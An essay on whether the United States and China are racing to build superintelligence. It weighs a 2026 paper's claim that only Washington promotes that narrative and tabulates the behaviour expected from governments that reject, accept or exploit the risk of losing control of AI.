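In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence exposes the United States to three dangers: losing the race, provoking a war, and people losing control of AI altogether. War could start without a deliberate attack on a rival's project. Racing would encourage governments to hand more military decisions to machines, perhaps even decisions about nuclear weapons. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could enter a crisis each believing it was stronger. The world gets a large share of its advanced chips from Taiwan, where the United States and China might well fight anyway.

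The most disputable claim Rendall and colleagues make is that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of a race to superintelligence. They say China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach it first, "at any rate in public". They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who traces the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which Rendall and colleagues compare with earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats.

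Chinese writers do use the language of racing. Zhou's September 2026 commentary, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), describes governments competing fiercely for the "commanding heights" of future development. Zhou lists Chinese successes with some pride, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came fourth in an independent comparison of 189 models. But Zhou describes a contest for industrial and technological leadership, not one that a country wins permanently by being the first to build a superintelligence.

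China's behaviour supports the claim better than its vocabulary does. The companies Zhou praises let anyone download the weights of their best models. A state that expected its next model to bring lasting dominance would be foolish to allow this. However, open release also suits companies that are behind and need customers, and Beijing could end it if they caught up.

Among Chinese companies, Alibaba names superintelligence as the goal of its investment plan. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls it "a very plain idea" that AI should improve itself. Self-improvement is the process most likely to lead to superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies take AGI seriously but superintelligence less so, which might explain why they discuss self-improvement so calmly.

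China's official press also discusses superintelligence. In January 2026 the People's Daily published a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, Peng and Zeng (彭 and 曾, 2026) talked about why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence. So Beijing's silence about a race does not mean that nobody there has thought about the technology.

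The claim also needs qualifying for the United States. Since Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", his talk of winning may refer to ordinary commercial and military leadership. Rendall and colleagues concede that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. Their claim is roughly right about what the two governments say in public, but it would be wrong about who is trying to build superintelligence.

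A mistaken American belief that China is racing for superintelligence matters because it could lead China to start racing. In a coordination game, an American government convinced that China is racing does better to race too, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may then feel compelled to join in. No one outside the two governments can rule out a secret Chinese programme, but there is little public evidence of one, considering how much American policy depends on it.

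### Evidence that would tell the governments apart

An offer to pause would reveal little about how seriously a government takes the risk, because a government that privately thinks the risk is small can make the offer as easily as it can issue a warning. It would then look for a way to cheat, while a government that feared losing control of AI would gain nothing by cheating.

A government that talks about the risk to gain an advantage has the same payoffs as one that openly rejects it, but it hides its real estimate of the risk in the hope that its rival will stop racing. The table lists the behaviour one would expect from each kind of government.

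| Situation | Rejects the risk | Accepts it but fears losing more | Talks about it for advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has verifiably stopped | Keeps building | Stops | Builds in secret |
| Inspectors ask to see its own projects | Sees no need for inspection | Agrees if the rival does too | Agrees in principle and bargains for gaps |
| Its lead grows | Uses the lead to pull further ahead | Spends part of the lead on safety | Uses the lead to pull further ahead |
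| Its researchers find a better way to control AI | Treats it as a trade secret | Shares it with the rival | Calls for sharing and gives little |

The last row comes from an argument by Rendall and colleagues. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even bitter competitors have reason to share alignment methods. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is an imperfect test, because some alignment methods also make AI more useful, and a government might withhold those for fear of falling behind.

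Neither country has yet faced the first situation, and each can plausibly say that the other has given it no chance to show restraint. In the third situation, the United States has had a lead for years without requiring its companies to give up any of it for safety. That is evidence against its government greatly fearing a loss of control, though the government may also believe the lead is too small to give any up. China has had no lead to give up, so its sincerity is harder to test. Its promised legislation would be evidence of sincerity if it limited what Chinese companies may train, because such limits would set China back even if the United States did nothing.

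An intelligence director, a trade official and a president in the same government can also view the risk differently, and policy may depend on which of them takes part in the decision. Trump went from talking about a "hoax" to talking about "joint guardrails" in under ten weeks, so a rival would want commitments that could hold even if he changed his mind again.

The incident channel could supply some of this evidence sooner than a treaty. A government that used it to report a loss of control in its own country, before its rival found out, would embarrass itself and reveal something about its capabilities, so it would have little reason to report unless it took the shared danger seriously. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put their guardrails in writing.
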